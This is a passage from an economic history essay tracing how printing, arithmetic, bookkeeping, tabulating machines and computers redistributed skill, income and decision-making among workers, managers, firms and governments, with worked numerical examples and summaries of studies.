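Innis noted that Buddhists were the first to print in this way on a large scale. In 932 the minister Feng Dao proposed an official edition of the Confucian classics, after seeing that booksellers offered many printed texts but not the classics. Government scholars prepared the text, and the edition was complete in 953. Under the Song dynasty, which began in 960, written examinations on the classics became a main route to high office.

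The emperor gained officials who owed their careers to his examinations and had spent their youth on texts his government had approved. The many candidates who failed had studied the same books, and some went home to teach. Cheaper books let more families compete, but mostly those that could support a son through years of study. Printing was only one cause of this change. The examinations were more than three centuries old when the Song came to power, and the wars that ended the Tang dynasty in 907 had already destroyed many of the aristocratic families that had dominated government.

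Song officials also tried to stop private printers from publishing works on frontier defence. They tightened the rules around 1090, after an envoy found Song books circulating in the rival Liao empire to the north.

### Printers who could move

European rulers had more trouble keeping out books printed abroad. By 1480 more than 110 presses were at work in towns across Western Europe, under many different governments. Coşgel and colleagues count competition between these jurisdictions among the reasons suppression was harder in Europe than in the Ottoman Empire. French authorities executed publishers of Protestant books but had no power over a workshop in Geneva. Galileo was under house arrest near Florence when a firm in Leiden printed his last major work in 1638.

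A ruler who drove printers out could also lose their skills to a rival. The brothers who opened Istanbul's first press had been connected with a Hebrew press at Híjar in Spain, and they acquired more equipment in Naples on their way east, according to Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*. In 1575 another Jewish printer and his son brought their own tools from Lublin in Poland to Istanbul.

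Moving abroad helped only if the printer could still reach his readers and they wanted what he sent. A German printer could move to the next territory and sell the same pamphlet, in the same language, to readers a few days' journey away. Venetian printers were safe from the sultan, but the Arabic Qur'an that two of them printed in the 1530s was full of errors. Sabev thinks Ottoman officials probably destroyed any copies that reached their ports.

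## Calculation: from merchants' skill to clerical routine

Arithmetic met less official resistance than the press. In 1299 the bankers' guild of Florence did forbid its members to use the new Hindu-Arabic digits for sums in their ledgers, probably because a cheat can turn a 0 into a 6 with one pen stroke. But the guild did not stop anyone from learning the digits, and Florence soon had some of the best arithmetic teachers in Europe. Five centuries later, a French government office was producing mathematical tables, and most of its staff only added and subtracted.

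### A merchant's multiplication

Suppose a merchant buys 247 bolts of cloth at 34 soldi each. He uses Hindu-Arabic numerals, the digits 0 to 9, which came to Europe from India through the Arabic-speaking world. He multiplies 247 by 4 to get 988 and by 30 to get 7,410, then adds the two to get 8,398 soldi. A merchant with only Roman numerals would move counters on a ruled table and write down the answer.

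The first merchant can also test his answer without repeating the work. He adds the digits of each number until one digit is left, so 247 becomes 13 and then 4, and 34 becomes 7. Four times 7 is 28, which reduces to 1, and his answer, 8,398, also reduces to 1. If he had written 8,298 by mistake, it would have reduced to 9. The test misses some errors, such as two digits in the wrong order.

Fractions were even more useful in trade. *Figuring Out* (Danna, 2021) translates a problem from an early fourteenth-century Pisan manual about a payment of 500 lire in Bologna. One silver coin, the bolognino, is worth 20 denari in Florence and 12 in Bologna. Another, the Guelf grosso, is worth 48 in Florence and 30 in Bologna, and a third, from Ancona, is worth 40 and 25. A merchant who sends bolognini from Florence needs coins worth 833⅓ lire in Florence. With either of the other coins he needs only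 800, a saving of 4 per cent.

Tuscan merchant-bankers made their living from small differences like this. With a bill of exchange, a customer paid a banker in one city, and an agent collected the equivalent in another city's money some weeks later, so no coins had to travel. Two such exchanges, out and back, could hide a loan at interest, which the Church prohibited. The lender's return depended on how exchange rates moved between the two. By the first half of the fourteenth century, Florentines held what one historian calls a "virtual monopoly of exchange" on the Rialto, the financial centre of Venice.

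### Every transaction twice

The same merchants developed double-entry bookkeeping, in which a clerk enters every transaction as a debit in one account and a credit in another. Suppose a merchant sells cloth to a draper named Piero for 60 florins on credit, and Piero later pays 40 in cash.

| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Piero takes the cloth | Piero's account, 60 | Cloth account, 60 |
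| Piero pays part of the price | Cash account, 40 | Piero's account, 40 |

Piero's account has debits of 60 and credits of 40, so he still owes 20. Across the whole ledger, debits and credits both total 100. If the clerk forgets to credit Piero, the totals are 100 and 60, and the clerk knows to look for a mistake. He would not notice if a dishonest agent left out a sale altogether, because both entries would be missing and the totals would still match.

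Merchants needed such accounts once they stopped travelling with their goods and ran distant branches by letter. A partner in Florence could compare his account for the Bruges branch with the one the branch kept for him. The accounts also let partners divide profits precisely. *A Numerical Revolution* (Danna, Iori and Mina, 2022) mentions a sixteenth-century partner whose share of each lira was 3 soldi, 5 denari and 17/23 of a denaro.

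### Cheap schools and slow neighbours

Italian boys learned this arithmetic in abacus schools, which, despite the name, taught written calculation. They started at about 10 or 11 and stayed for about two years. Historians have identified more than 70 masters who taught in over 20 Florentine schools. Small shopkeepers could afford the fees, and smaller towns often paid the master from public funds. Pistoia's government explained that merchants and artisans could not run their businesses properly without arithmetic. Unlike in Egypt, no palace or temple reserved the skill for its own officials.

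Outside Italy the skill stayed scarce for much longer. Danna catalogued 1,280 arithmetic manuals written between 1202 and 1600. Italians dominated production until the mid-fifteenth century. Manuals became established in southern and central Europe between about 1475 and 1525, and in the north only after that. The first known manual from Lübeck, a leading Baltic port, to use the new numerals dates from 1547, and the first from Bruges probably from 1569. *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals* (Danna 2026) credits the spread to hundreds of ordinary merchants, schoolmasters and artisans.

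These people mostly carried the numerals overland. German merchant families sent their sons to Venice to learn business, and some later supported arithmetic schools at home. One was Jakob Fugger of Augsburg, who became an international banker on the Italian scale. Bruges had a rich cloth industry, but Florentines dominated its international finance in the fourteenth century. English merchants still found exchange calculations "of the greatest difficulty" in the late fifteenth century.

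It is not clear why the north took so long. The Hanseatic League, an association of northern trading towns, did most of its business across the North Sea and the Baltic and may have had less use for Italian methods. Its merchants may also have distrusted foreign techniques, or southern merchants may have kept theirs secret, though the number of young Germans who trained in Venice makes this less likely. The digits alone were not enough to create a banking industry. Indian and Arab mathematicians had used them for centuries, yet merchants in the Islamic world apparently did not use their own bills of exchange to lend money.

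Danna and colleagues tried to measure how much arithmetic contributed to population growth in 815 European cities. Cities with at least one arithmetic manual ended the following century about 15 per cent larger than otherwise similar cities. When they compared each city with itself over time, the estimate fell to about 8 per cent and was not statistically significant. Pairing cities with and without manuals gave an estimate of 11 per cent. Using distance from the first city in the same country to have a manual as an instrumental variable gave 107 per cent.

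An arithmetic school is unlikely to have doubled a city's population. Many of the first cities, such as London and Lyon, were commercial centres, so places nearby may have grown for other reasons. A prosperous town could also more easily pay a teacher. The best evidence that the manuals mattered at all is Dittmar and Seabold's finding, which Danna cites, that printed business manuals increased city growth, while other books had no robust relationship with it.

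Nobody could own the ten digits, so once manuals were cheap and teachers easy to find, the Italians' advantage passed to anyone who took the trouble to learn. The skill could still spread slowly. Samuel Pepys became a senior official of the English navy in 1660 and then had to take private lessons in basic arithmetic.

### Plantation accounts

Better accounts help the people who direct work using them, sometimes at the expense of the people whose work they record. In *Accounting for Slavery*, Rosenthal (2018) studied the records of plantations in the West Indies and the American South. Planters recorded enslaved people's daily output, moved them from crop to crop as an experiment, and planned their meals and lodging. They offered some rewards and threatened brutal punishment.

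Suppose a woman picks 150 pounds of cotton on Monday and 110 on Thursday. An overseer might not notice the difference without a written record, but with one he can punish her for it or make her best day the minimum. Some planters bought ready-made account books to keep such records, including a popular series by the agricultural writer Thomas Affleck. Planters also listed enslaved people as assets and depreciated them, reducing their recorded value over time. They did this decades before depreciation became a common accounting technique, according to the Business History Conference's summary of Rosenthal's book.

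Southern productivity rose sharply in the mid-nineteenth century. According to Harvard Magazine's *When Capital Trumps Labor*, economists have attributed the rise to agricultural innovations such as new cotton seeds, and historians to greater violence. Rosenthal finds evidence of both in the account books, because planters combined several methods.

An opinion article in Mises Wire disputes the importance of the accounts, arguing that planters often left the pages for tracking work blank and kept the records mainly to hold overseers accountable for the estate's property. The blank pages are a good reason to doubt that most planters managed by numbers, but they are less relevant to the planters who filled them in. The surviving records in Rosenthal's sample are not typical, though Harvard Magazine reports that she thinks the habit extended well down the plantation hierarchy. No one knows how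 much extra cotton the bookkeeping produced.

In Harvard Business Review's *plantations practiced modern management*, Rosenthal says it is unclear whether these books are directly linked to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers to set their pace, although Taylor's associate Henry Gantt was born on a plantation.

### Logarithms made like pins

While planters used numbers to control field work, a French engineer turned calculation itself into work that a manager could divide up. In 1793 Gaspard de Prony, who was already running a land survey for a new property tax, took on the job of producing new mathematical tables. The revolutionary government was dividing the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, so surveyors and astronomers needed new trigonometric tables. They also needed logarithms, which let people multiply large numbers by adding smaller ones. Prony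 realised that even with three or four skilled assistants he would not finish in his lifetime. By his own account, he then opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the passage on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

The English mathematician Charles Babbage made the project famous in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into starting numbers and checked the results. A third group, which Babbage put at 60 to 80 people, did the additions and subtractions.

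They used the method of differences. The table applies it to the formula x² + x + 41.

| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 10 | 2 |

Each first difference is the gap between a value and the one above it, and each second difference is the gap between two first differences. For this formula the second difference is always 2. To fill in the last row, a worker adds 2 to 8 to get 10, and then adds 10 to 61 to get 71. He can continue the table indefinitely without knowing the formula.

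Logarithms are less convenient because their differences are never exactly constant, but the higher-order differences hardly change over a short stretch. Prony's mathematicians therefore worked out a new starting row every 200 steps, sometimes with differences up to the seventh order, and the third group filled in the rows between. A mistake in one row spoiled every row below it until the next starting row.

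The third group was probably much smaller than Babbage thought. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, reconstructs the project from the archives and counts eight mathematicians and 15 calculators in the first round. In September 1795 one calculator, Louis Saget, complained that he earned 2,600 francs a year when the others earned 3,400, though he could work out 200 logarithms a day. Prony raised his pay to 3,000. Around the end of that year a calculator earned 3,750 francs a year and Prony 12,000.

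Babbage also reported that nine-tenths of the third group knew only addition and subtraction, and that these workers were usually more accurate than those who knew more. But according to Peaucelle, the first round took nine months and left so many errors that Prony had all the tables calculated again. Although simple steps had made the arithmetic easy, finding the mistakes took more people and far longer. During this second round, 45 of the bureau's 75 employees were recalculating and checking, and they did not finish until February 1798. By then Prony had lost his political support, and the government never published the full tables.

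### Buying only the skill required

Smith had attributed the gains from dividing labour to practice, time saved and the invention of machines. Babbage added that it also lowers the wage bill, because an employer who splits a job can buy for each part "precisely that quantity of skill and knowledge which is required for it".

In his figures for pin-making, for example, daily wages ranged from 4½ pence for a boy who coiled wire to 72 pence (6 shillings) for the man who coated the pins with tin. Ten people sharing the work made a pound of pins for about 13 pence in wages. If the highest-paid man had done everything, even at the same speed, the wages would have been about 46 pence.

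This kind of deskilling shifts income because the employer has to bargain with only a few experts. Competition affects who keeps the saving. A manufacturer with many rivals may have to pass it on to customers through lower prices, while one with a secret process or a patent can keep more of it.

Babbage expected a machine to replace Prony's third group entirely. The British government spent about £17,000 on his Difference Engine, which he never completed. Observatories, insurers and armies kept employing people to calculate, and "computer" remained a job title until the 1940s.

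### Women computers

From the 1880s onwards, the Harvard College Observatory hired many women, often at 25 cents an hour, to measure photographs of the sky and do the calculations that followed. The director, Edward Pickering, argued that an observatory could save money by giving routine work to unskilled, inexpensive workers under careful supervision.

Some of Pickering's low-paid staff were skilled. Williamina Fleming, once his housemaid, classified more than 10,000 stars and took charge of the observatory's photographs. In 1900 she complained in her journal that she earned $1,500 a year while some of the men earned $2,500. Pickering could pay her less for skilled work because few other scientific employers would hire a woman, so he did not have to match a better offer.

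The Mathematical Tables Project in New York was closer to Prony's scheme. The US government opened it in 1938 to employ people who had lost their jobs in the Depression, and at its peak it had about 450 workers, many with little schooling. The mathematician Gertrude Blanch designed worksheets that broke each calculation into small steps, and some groups did only one operation, such as addition. Unlike Prony, she planned the checks from the start, and the tables became known for their accuracy.

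### Hollerith's cards

By then machines had taken over much of the counting in large offices. Herman Hollerith, an American engineer who had worked on the 1880 census, built the first system to do this on a large scale. A clerk punched holes in a card to record a person's age, sex, birthplace and other details. Another clerk placed the card in a press and lowered a set of pins onto it. At each hole, a pin passed through into a small cup of mercury and completed an electric circuit, which advanced a counter by one.

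In 1889 the Census Office tested three methods on the records of about 10,500 people in St Louis.

| Method | Copying the records | Counting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollerith's punched cards | 72 h 27 min | 5 h 28 min | 77 h 55 min |
| Charles Pidgin's coloured cards | 110 h 56 min | 44 h 41 min | 155 h 37 min |
| William Hunt's paper slips | 144 h 25 min | 55 h 22 min | 199 h 47 min |

Hollerith's machine counted eight times as fast as its nearest rival, but clerks still had to punch the cards, which took 93 per cent of the total time. The machine replaced people who sorted and counted, and created a repetitive new job punching cards.

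The Census Office used Hollerith's system for the 1890 census and had a population total within weeks. Its workforce peaked at 3,143, up from 1,495 for the previous census, and the total cost rose from $5.8 million to $11.5 million, while the population grew by only a quarter. The office was asking more questions and publishing more detailed tables, which the machines had made practical. Because so much else changed, we cannot work out from these totals how much the machines saved.

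The ten digits and Hollerith's tabulator both made calculation easier for people with modest training. Anyone could copy the digits, but customers had to pay Hollerith for the tabulator because he held the patents and rented out his machines instead of selling them. Employers could replace a punch clerk more easily, since they could teach her skill to someone else fairly quickly.

Hollerith's control did not last. The Census Bureau objected to his charges and developed its own machines for the 1910 census, much as Pergamum had turned to parchment when it could not get papyrus. By then he also had railways and other businesses as customers. In 1911 he sold his company for about $2.3 million, and it became part of the firm later called IBM. Governments later used punched cards to track their populations, in some cases to persecute people.

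Routine office work brought workers gains as well as losses. Women held about one in 40 American clerical jobs in 1870 and about half by 1930, by which time the number of these jobs had grown many times over. A man who had expected to rise from bookkeeper to partner could reasonably feel that his trade had declined, but the same job could be an improvement for a woman whose alternative was factory work or domestic service.

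### From computing to programming

A few human computers moved into more skilled work when electronic machines arrived. During the Second World War, the US Army employed nearly 200 women to calculate the paths of shells, some at a starting salary of $1,620 a year. Calculating one path took about 20 hours with a desk calculator. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the Army, could do it in about 30 seconds.

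In 1945 the Army chose six of the women to prepare problems for ENIAC. They had no programming manual, so they worked out from the wiring diagrams how to set the switches and cables for each step. They could do this because they already knew how to break a long calculation into parts. ENIAC replaced their arithmetic but complemented this knowledge. One of them, Betty Holberton, later helped develop the programming language COBOL.

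This is an exception to the pattern of deskilling, but a small one. The Army promoted six of nearly 200 women, and most of the six had studied mathematics at university. Prony's adders and Hollerith's punch clerks saw only one step of the work and had much less chance to learn the rest.

New skills did not always bring authority. Dorothy Vaughan became head of a segregated group of black women computers at the Langley aeronautics laboratory in Virginia in 1949. As electronic computers took over the calculations, she learned the programming language FORTRAN and taught it to her colleagues. The laboratory closed her unit in 1958 when it ended segregated offices. She worked there as a programmer until she retired in 1971 and never received another management post.

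## Computers at work: which workers, managers and firms gained

By the time Dorothy Vaughan retired, computers were moving from laboratories into banks, insurance offices and factories. Economists have since asked how many workers moved into more skilled jobs, as she did, and how much of the gain went to managers and owners instead.

### Work that follows rules

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules a programmer has written. Routine tasks can still be difficult for people. Adding up a long ledger takes training and concentration, but a programmer can write down all the rules for doing it. Most adults can read scrawled handwriting on a cheque without effort, yet in 2003 nobody could write down how they did it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described this kind of skill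 when he said that "we can know more than we can tell".

Computers substitute for workers in routine tasks, including much of what bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do. They complement people who analyse, persuade and manage, because these people use the results of routine work. A lawyer who can search every earlier case in minutes can prepare a better argument, so her time is worth more to a client. Computers have made little difference to manual work without fixed rules, such as cleaning an office.

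The three economists write a firm's output as (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where R is routine labour, C is computer power, N is non-routine labour, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. They add R and C because either can do the routine tasks, so an hour of routine work cannot earn more than the price of the computer power that would replace it.

Suppose β is one half, routine and non-routine work both pay $20 an hour, and the computer power needed to do an hour of routine work also costs $20. If the price of that computer power falls to $10, routine work pays $10 too. Firms buy more computing until they have four times as much routine output as before for each hour of non-routine work, which then pays $40. Some routine workers switch to the better-paid tasks, and those who would be bad at them stay and accept the lower wage. The effects are less extreme in real offices, since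 a computer is rarely a perfect replacement for a clerk.

To test the model, Autor, Levy and Murnane combined official descriptions of what each American occupation involved with census data on who held which jobs between 1960 and 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s, while analytical and interpersonal work grew. The changes were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. Those industries had hardly shifted in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. The pattern also appeared among men and women separately and at every level of education, so women's entry into the workforce and longer schooling cannot be the main explanation.

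The changes in tasks account for about 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, as when secretaries spent less time retyping letters and more time organising meetings. In earlier offices, Hollerith's tabulators had created work for thousands of punch clerks, whereas computers could do the clerical work themselves.

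"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" stated that non-routine thinking did "not (yet)" lend itself to computerisation, and gave driving through city traffic as an example of a task beyond the reach of programmed rules. By 2014 Autor was describing how to get round this by building machines that infer the rules from human examples. Computers can now drive in traffic and read handwriting. The distinction between substitutes and complements is still useful, but whether someone can write down the rules is no longer a good guide to which tasks a machine can do.

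### Automation and unequal wages

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used the same approach to explain wage inequality in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth, and estimated how many of each group's tasks firms had automated between 1980 and 2016. They attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the change in wage gaps between groups to this loss of tasks. They estimate that automation left men without a high-school diploma earning about 9 per cent less, after inflation, than they otherwise would have.

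No statistical office records which tasks firms automate, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation from falls in the share of an industry's income going to workers. They assigned the loss to the groups that did most of the industry's routine work. But workers' share can also fall for other reasons, such as a few firms becoming able to charge higher prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar results when they counted only the part of the fall they could link to robots, specialised machinery and software, which makes this objection less serious.

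The main dispute is about timing. David Card and John DiNardo argued in 2002 that wage inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s, when few people used a computer at work, and then levelled off in the 1990s while computers kept improving. In the early 1980s inflation was also eroding the federal minimum wage, and unions were losing members. The effects of automation and weaker unions overlap, because workers whom a machine could replace are in a poor position to strike. So the 50 to 70 per cent is better read as the share of inequality that followed the pattern of automation than as the amount that would have disappeared without it. The figure also covers only differences between groups, so it leaves out most of the rise in executives' pay relative to colleagues with the same education.

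Automation had displaced workers before 1980 without such effects on wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this was because the economy used to create new tasks for people about as fast as it automated old ones. Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* reports their estimate that between 1987 and 2016 displacement came to 16 per cent and new tasks to only 10 per cent. Acemoglu added that many of the new jobs of the 1960s and 1970s had suited low-skilled workers, while later ones mostly went to people with more skills.

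### The telephone operators

The wage estimates combine many technologies and occupations. The telephone dial is a simpler case because it replaced one task in one job, usually across a whole town at once.

In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1920 AT&T, which ran most of the American network, was the country's largest employer, and almost all its operators were young, white, American-born women. Manual switching became more expensive as the network grew, because the number of possible pairs of callers rises much faster than the number of subscribers, from 4,950 pairs with 100 subscribers to 499,500 with 1,000. Inventors had built a mechanical switch in the 1880s, but AT&T began installing such equipment only in the late 1910s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2023), Feigenbaum and Gross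 explain that the operators' work was connected to nearly every other part of the company's business, and that AT&T took almost a century to automate the job completely.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) measures what happened to the women who worked as telephone operators. It covers 2,846 American cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dial telephones by 1940. When a city switched was partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

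Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual operators from one census to the next, because many women had changed their names when they married. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had not switched.

Ten years later, women who had been operators in the cities with dial telephones were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, which reduced the share who stayed in the job by about a third. Women over 25 had the most to lose, because they were the most likely to have made a career of it, and they were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still worked had moved to occupations that paid roughly 5 per cent less than they could have expected. Very few found similar work at a hotel or office switchboard. In most cities AT&T was the only telephone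 company, so experienced operators could not move to a rival.

The US Women's Bureau interviewed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops and offices. But many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

Younger women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. They were just as likely to have a job as young women in other cities. Among those in work, the share employed as operators was about 1.5 percentage points lower, while the share working as typists or secretaries was 0.5 points higher and the share working in restaurants was 0.8 points higher. The secretarial jobs paid about as much as telephone work, but the restaurant jobs, which mainly went to the youngest, paid less. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in industries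 that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

This is good evidence that a local economy can absorb the loss of a large occupation. It is weaker evidence about pay, because wages first appear in the 1940 census and the data cannot rule out a rise or fall of 10 per cent. The recovery also depended on demand in other parts of the economy. In cities that relied on manufacturing, or where the Depression had left businesses short of customers, the job losses appear to have outweighed the new work. Operators were only about 2 per cent of employed young women at any one time. A technology that replaced several large occupations at once would leave fewer growing occupations for people to move into.

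### When to ask the manager

Wages are not a measure of who makes the decisions at work. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modeled the firm as a way of sharing knowledge. In his model, workers learn to solve the common problems and refer the rest to a manager who knows how to solve them.

Suppose each worker faces one problem an hour, solves a share z of these problems and passes the rest to a manager, who spends h hours on each. Each worker therefore takes up a fraction h(1 − z) of the manager's time, so one manager can serve n = 1/(h(1 − z)) workers.

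| | Share workers solve (z) | Manager's time per referred problem (h) | Workers per manager (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Better communication | 0.7 | 0.125 | about 27 |
| Better information | 0.9 | 0.25 | 40 |

In the second row, e-mail or a video call has halved the time it takes to ask for help. The firm trains workers until teaching them one more kind of problem would cost more than the manager's time it saves. When asking takes less time, training saves less, so the firm stops training earlier and workers solve fewer problems themselves. The number of workers per manager could rise or fall. If z fell to 0.6, each manager would again have 20 workers, and if it fell further, fewer than 20.

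In the third row, workers can look up answers in a database. This makes learning easier, so they solve more problems themselves and interrupt the manager less.

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with an ambassador and a nurse. An ambassador in a distant capital once had to decide matters of war and peace because instructions from home took too long to arrive. With instant communication, ministers make those decisions. A nurse with good diagnostic information can treat many patients who would once have needed a doctor.

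The model doesn't include bargaining, but it suggests who would be in a stronger bargaining position. A worker who refers more problems to a manager needs less training and is easier to replace, much like Prony's adders. A manager who makes decisions for 27 people instead of 20 is worth more to the firm, and it matters more to the firm whether that manager is good or mediocre.

### Software in a thousand factories

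Bloom and colleagues tested the model on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and divided the tasks. Workers had most of the say over pace in only 11 per cent of cases.

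The researchers matched the answers to data on each firm's software. They counted two kinds as information tools: enterprise resource planning systems, which let a plant manager see orders, stocks and finances in one place, and computer-aided design and manufacturing software, which helps production workers solve technical problems. The communication tool was an intranet, a private network linking a company's sites.

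Plant managers with a planning system had about a fifth of a standard deviation more autonomy from headquarters, and those with an intranet had about that much less. In plants with design software, production workers had more autonomy and more people reported directly to the plant manager, as the model predicts. Workers had less autonomy in plants with an intranet, but this result was not statistically significant. The evidence that communication tools centralise decisions is therefore stronger for plant managers than for production workers.

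Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been keener to buy planning systems. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used firms' distance from Walldorf, much as economists studying printing used distance from Mainz. SAP, the leading supplier of planning systems, started in the small German town of Walldorf in 1972, and firms closer to it were more likely to have such a system. Distance predicted only the use of SAP's own product and had no clear relation to intranets or firm size, which is reassuring. Using this method, they estimated that planning systems increased plant managers' autonomy, but the effect was so much larger than in the simple comparison that its size is hard to believe.

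The study's most persuasive finding is that the two kinds of tool had opposite effects. Both kinds should have centralised decisions if computers mainly helped headquarters watch its managers, or decentralised them if computers mainly helped plants coordinate with one another. Some tools do help employers watch people. Bloom and colleagues cite research on American trucking, where on-board computers made it easier to check how carefully drivers drove, and companies then left less to the drivers' judgement.

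The software data come from 2000 to 2006, and many later products combine a database with a messaging system, so it is harder to predict which effect would be stronger today. People who are given more decisions to make are also not necessarily paid more for making them.

### Large firms with small wage bills

Owners' gains are easier to see in the labour share, the part of an economy's or a firm's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It was fairly stable for much of the twentieth century but has since fallen in many countries. In the United States the fall has been especially clear since 2000.

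Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that workers' share of income fell because sales moved to firms where that share was already small, not because most firms reduced it. In their model, a firm's labour share is α/m, where α is the weight of labour in production and m is the markup (the price divided by the cost of making one more unit). The most productive firms can charge less than their rivals and still have a high markup, so they pay out a smaller share of their income in wages.

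In an industry where α is 0.72, an ordinary firm with a markup of 1.2 has a labour share of 60 per cent, and a superstar firm with a markup of 1.8 has one of 40 per cent. If the superstar produces a fifth of the industry's income, the industry's labour share is 56 per cent. If the superstar grows to produce half, the industry's share falls to 50 per cent, even though neither firm's own labour share has changed.

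The researchers checked this against census records of American firms since 1982 in six sectors, from manufacturing to finance. In most industries, sales had become more concentrated in a few firms, and the labour share had fallen most where concentration had risen most. It fell largely because sales shifted to firms with lower labour shares, as the theory predicts. They found similar patterns in other rich countries.

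Their theory depends on something favouring the most productive firms, and computers are one candidate. Walmart, for example, spent heavily on systems to track its stock and deliveries, which a small chain could hardly have afforded. In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020), Bessen finds that software firms build for their own use accounts for most of the rise in concentration, and that the four largest firms in each industry benefit most. *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that companies outside the software industry spent $19 billion a year on such software in 1985 and now spend more than $240 billion. The top four firms in each industry have increased their spending eightfold since 2000.

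A retailer cannot copy Walmart's system from a book, the way merchants all over Europe could copy the ten digits from a cheap manual. Bessen therefore thinks computers now protect leading firms more than they threaten them. EnterpriseAM quotes his estimate that the chance of a top-four firm losing its place within four years has fallen from over 20 per cent to around 10 per cent.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues take a more favourable view of the large firms. Industries that became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth, and customers may have moved to the leading firms because they offered better value. Both accounts may be true of the same company at different times, if it wins customers with low prices and then uses its systems to keep rivals out. The industry's labour share falls in both stages, but consumers gain more in the first.

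Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, connect computers to the labour share more directly. Using census data on individual firms, they find that information technology increases a firm's sales more than its workforce. A company that has built a good ordering system can install it in another hundred branches without hiring more people to design it.

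In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2022), Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann show that the largest 1 per cent of American companies have been increasing their share of assets and sales for a century. This rise began before businesses had computers, so computers alone cannot explain it. The labour share hardly changed for much of that time, so rising concentration does not automatically reduce it. However, the paper finds that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology. Since the 1970s the rise has been strongest in services, retail and wholesale trade, where large firms used computers to run many branches.

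### Other reasons for labour's smaller share

Cheaper machines could reduce labour's share of income even without superstar firms. When equipment gets cheaper, firms buy more of it but pay less for each unit. Capital's share therefore rises only if firms replace workers with machines readily enough for the extra quantity to outweigh the lower price. Economists measure how readily firms do this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which has to be above 1 for capital's share to rise. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated that it is, but most other estimates are below 1.

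Trade with China does not seem to explain the fall in labour's share. Autor, Dorn and colleagues find that American manufacturers more exposed to foreign competition cut jobs, but labour's share fell no more at these firms than at other manufacturers. The share also fell in shops and utilities, which face little competition from imports. Weaker unions and weaker antitrust enforcement may have contributed, though the share also fell in countries with different rules.

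Accounting may explain part of the fall in labor's share of output. National statisticians now count software spending as investment, which raises measured output and the part of it that goes to capital. Some business owners also take their pay as profit for tax reasons. Neither explains the whole fall. Payroll has also declined relative to sales, and the classification of software doesn't affect that ratio.

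The American labour share has continued to fall. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that it fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since official records began in 1947. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a further drop of 0.7 per cent in the third quarter. The Bureau's index implies that the share had already fallen to about 56 per cent in 2017, so about 8 of the 11 points were lost before companies had chatbots or AI agents that could replace workers. S&P Global (2026) reports that some economists link the latest declines to artificial intelligence.

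Workers' pay can rise even when their share of output falls. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that output per hour grew by 2.9 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the labour share fell by 1.4 per cent over the same period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures imply that average hourly pay, measured against the prices businesses charged, rose by about 1.5 per cent. Workers gained, but owners gained more. The average includes executives' bonuses, which the Bureau counts as labour income, so a typical worker's pay may have risen by less.

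## Computers and networks in the hands of governments and their opponents

Governments bought computers in the same decades as large firms and for similar work, such as payroll, billing and record-keeping. By 1976 more than 90 per cent of American cities with over 50,000 people used computers, according to *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979). Some reformers hoped that better data would make city government more efficient. Other observers expected computers to give power to unelected technical experts.

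### Influence in 42 city halls

In *Computers and politics* (1982), the American researchers James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer rejected both predictions. They argued that computing mostly strengthened whoever already dominated a local government, and called this reinforcement politics.

Kraemer and Dutton's 1979 article tested the idea in 42 cities chosen to differ in how they organised and used computing. In 1976 six investigators spent an average of three person-weeks on each city, interviewing officials and searching records. Usually two of them then judged whether computing had increased or reduced the influence of each kind of official.

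| Officials | Why computing might have favoured them | Cities where they gained influence |
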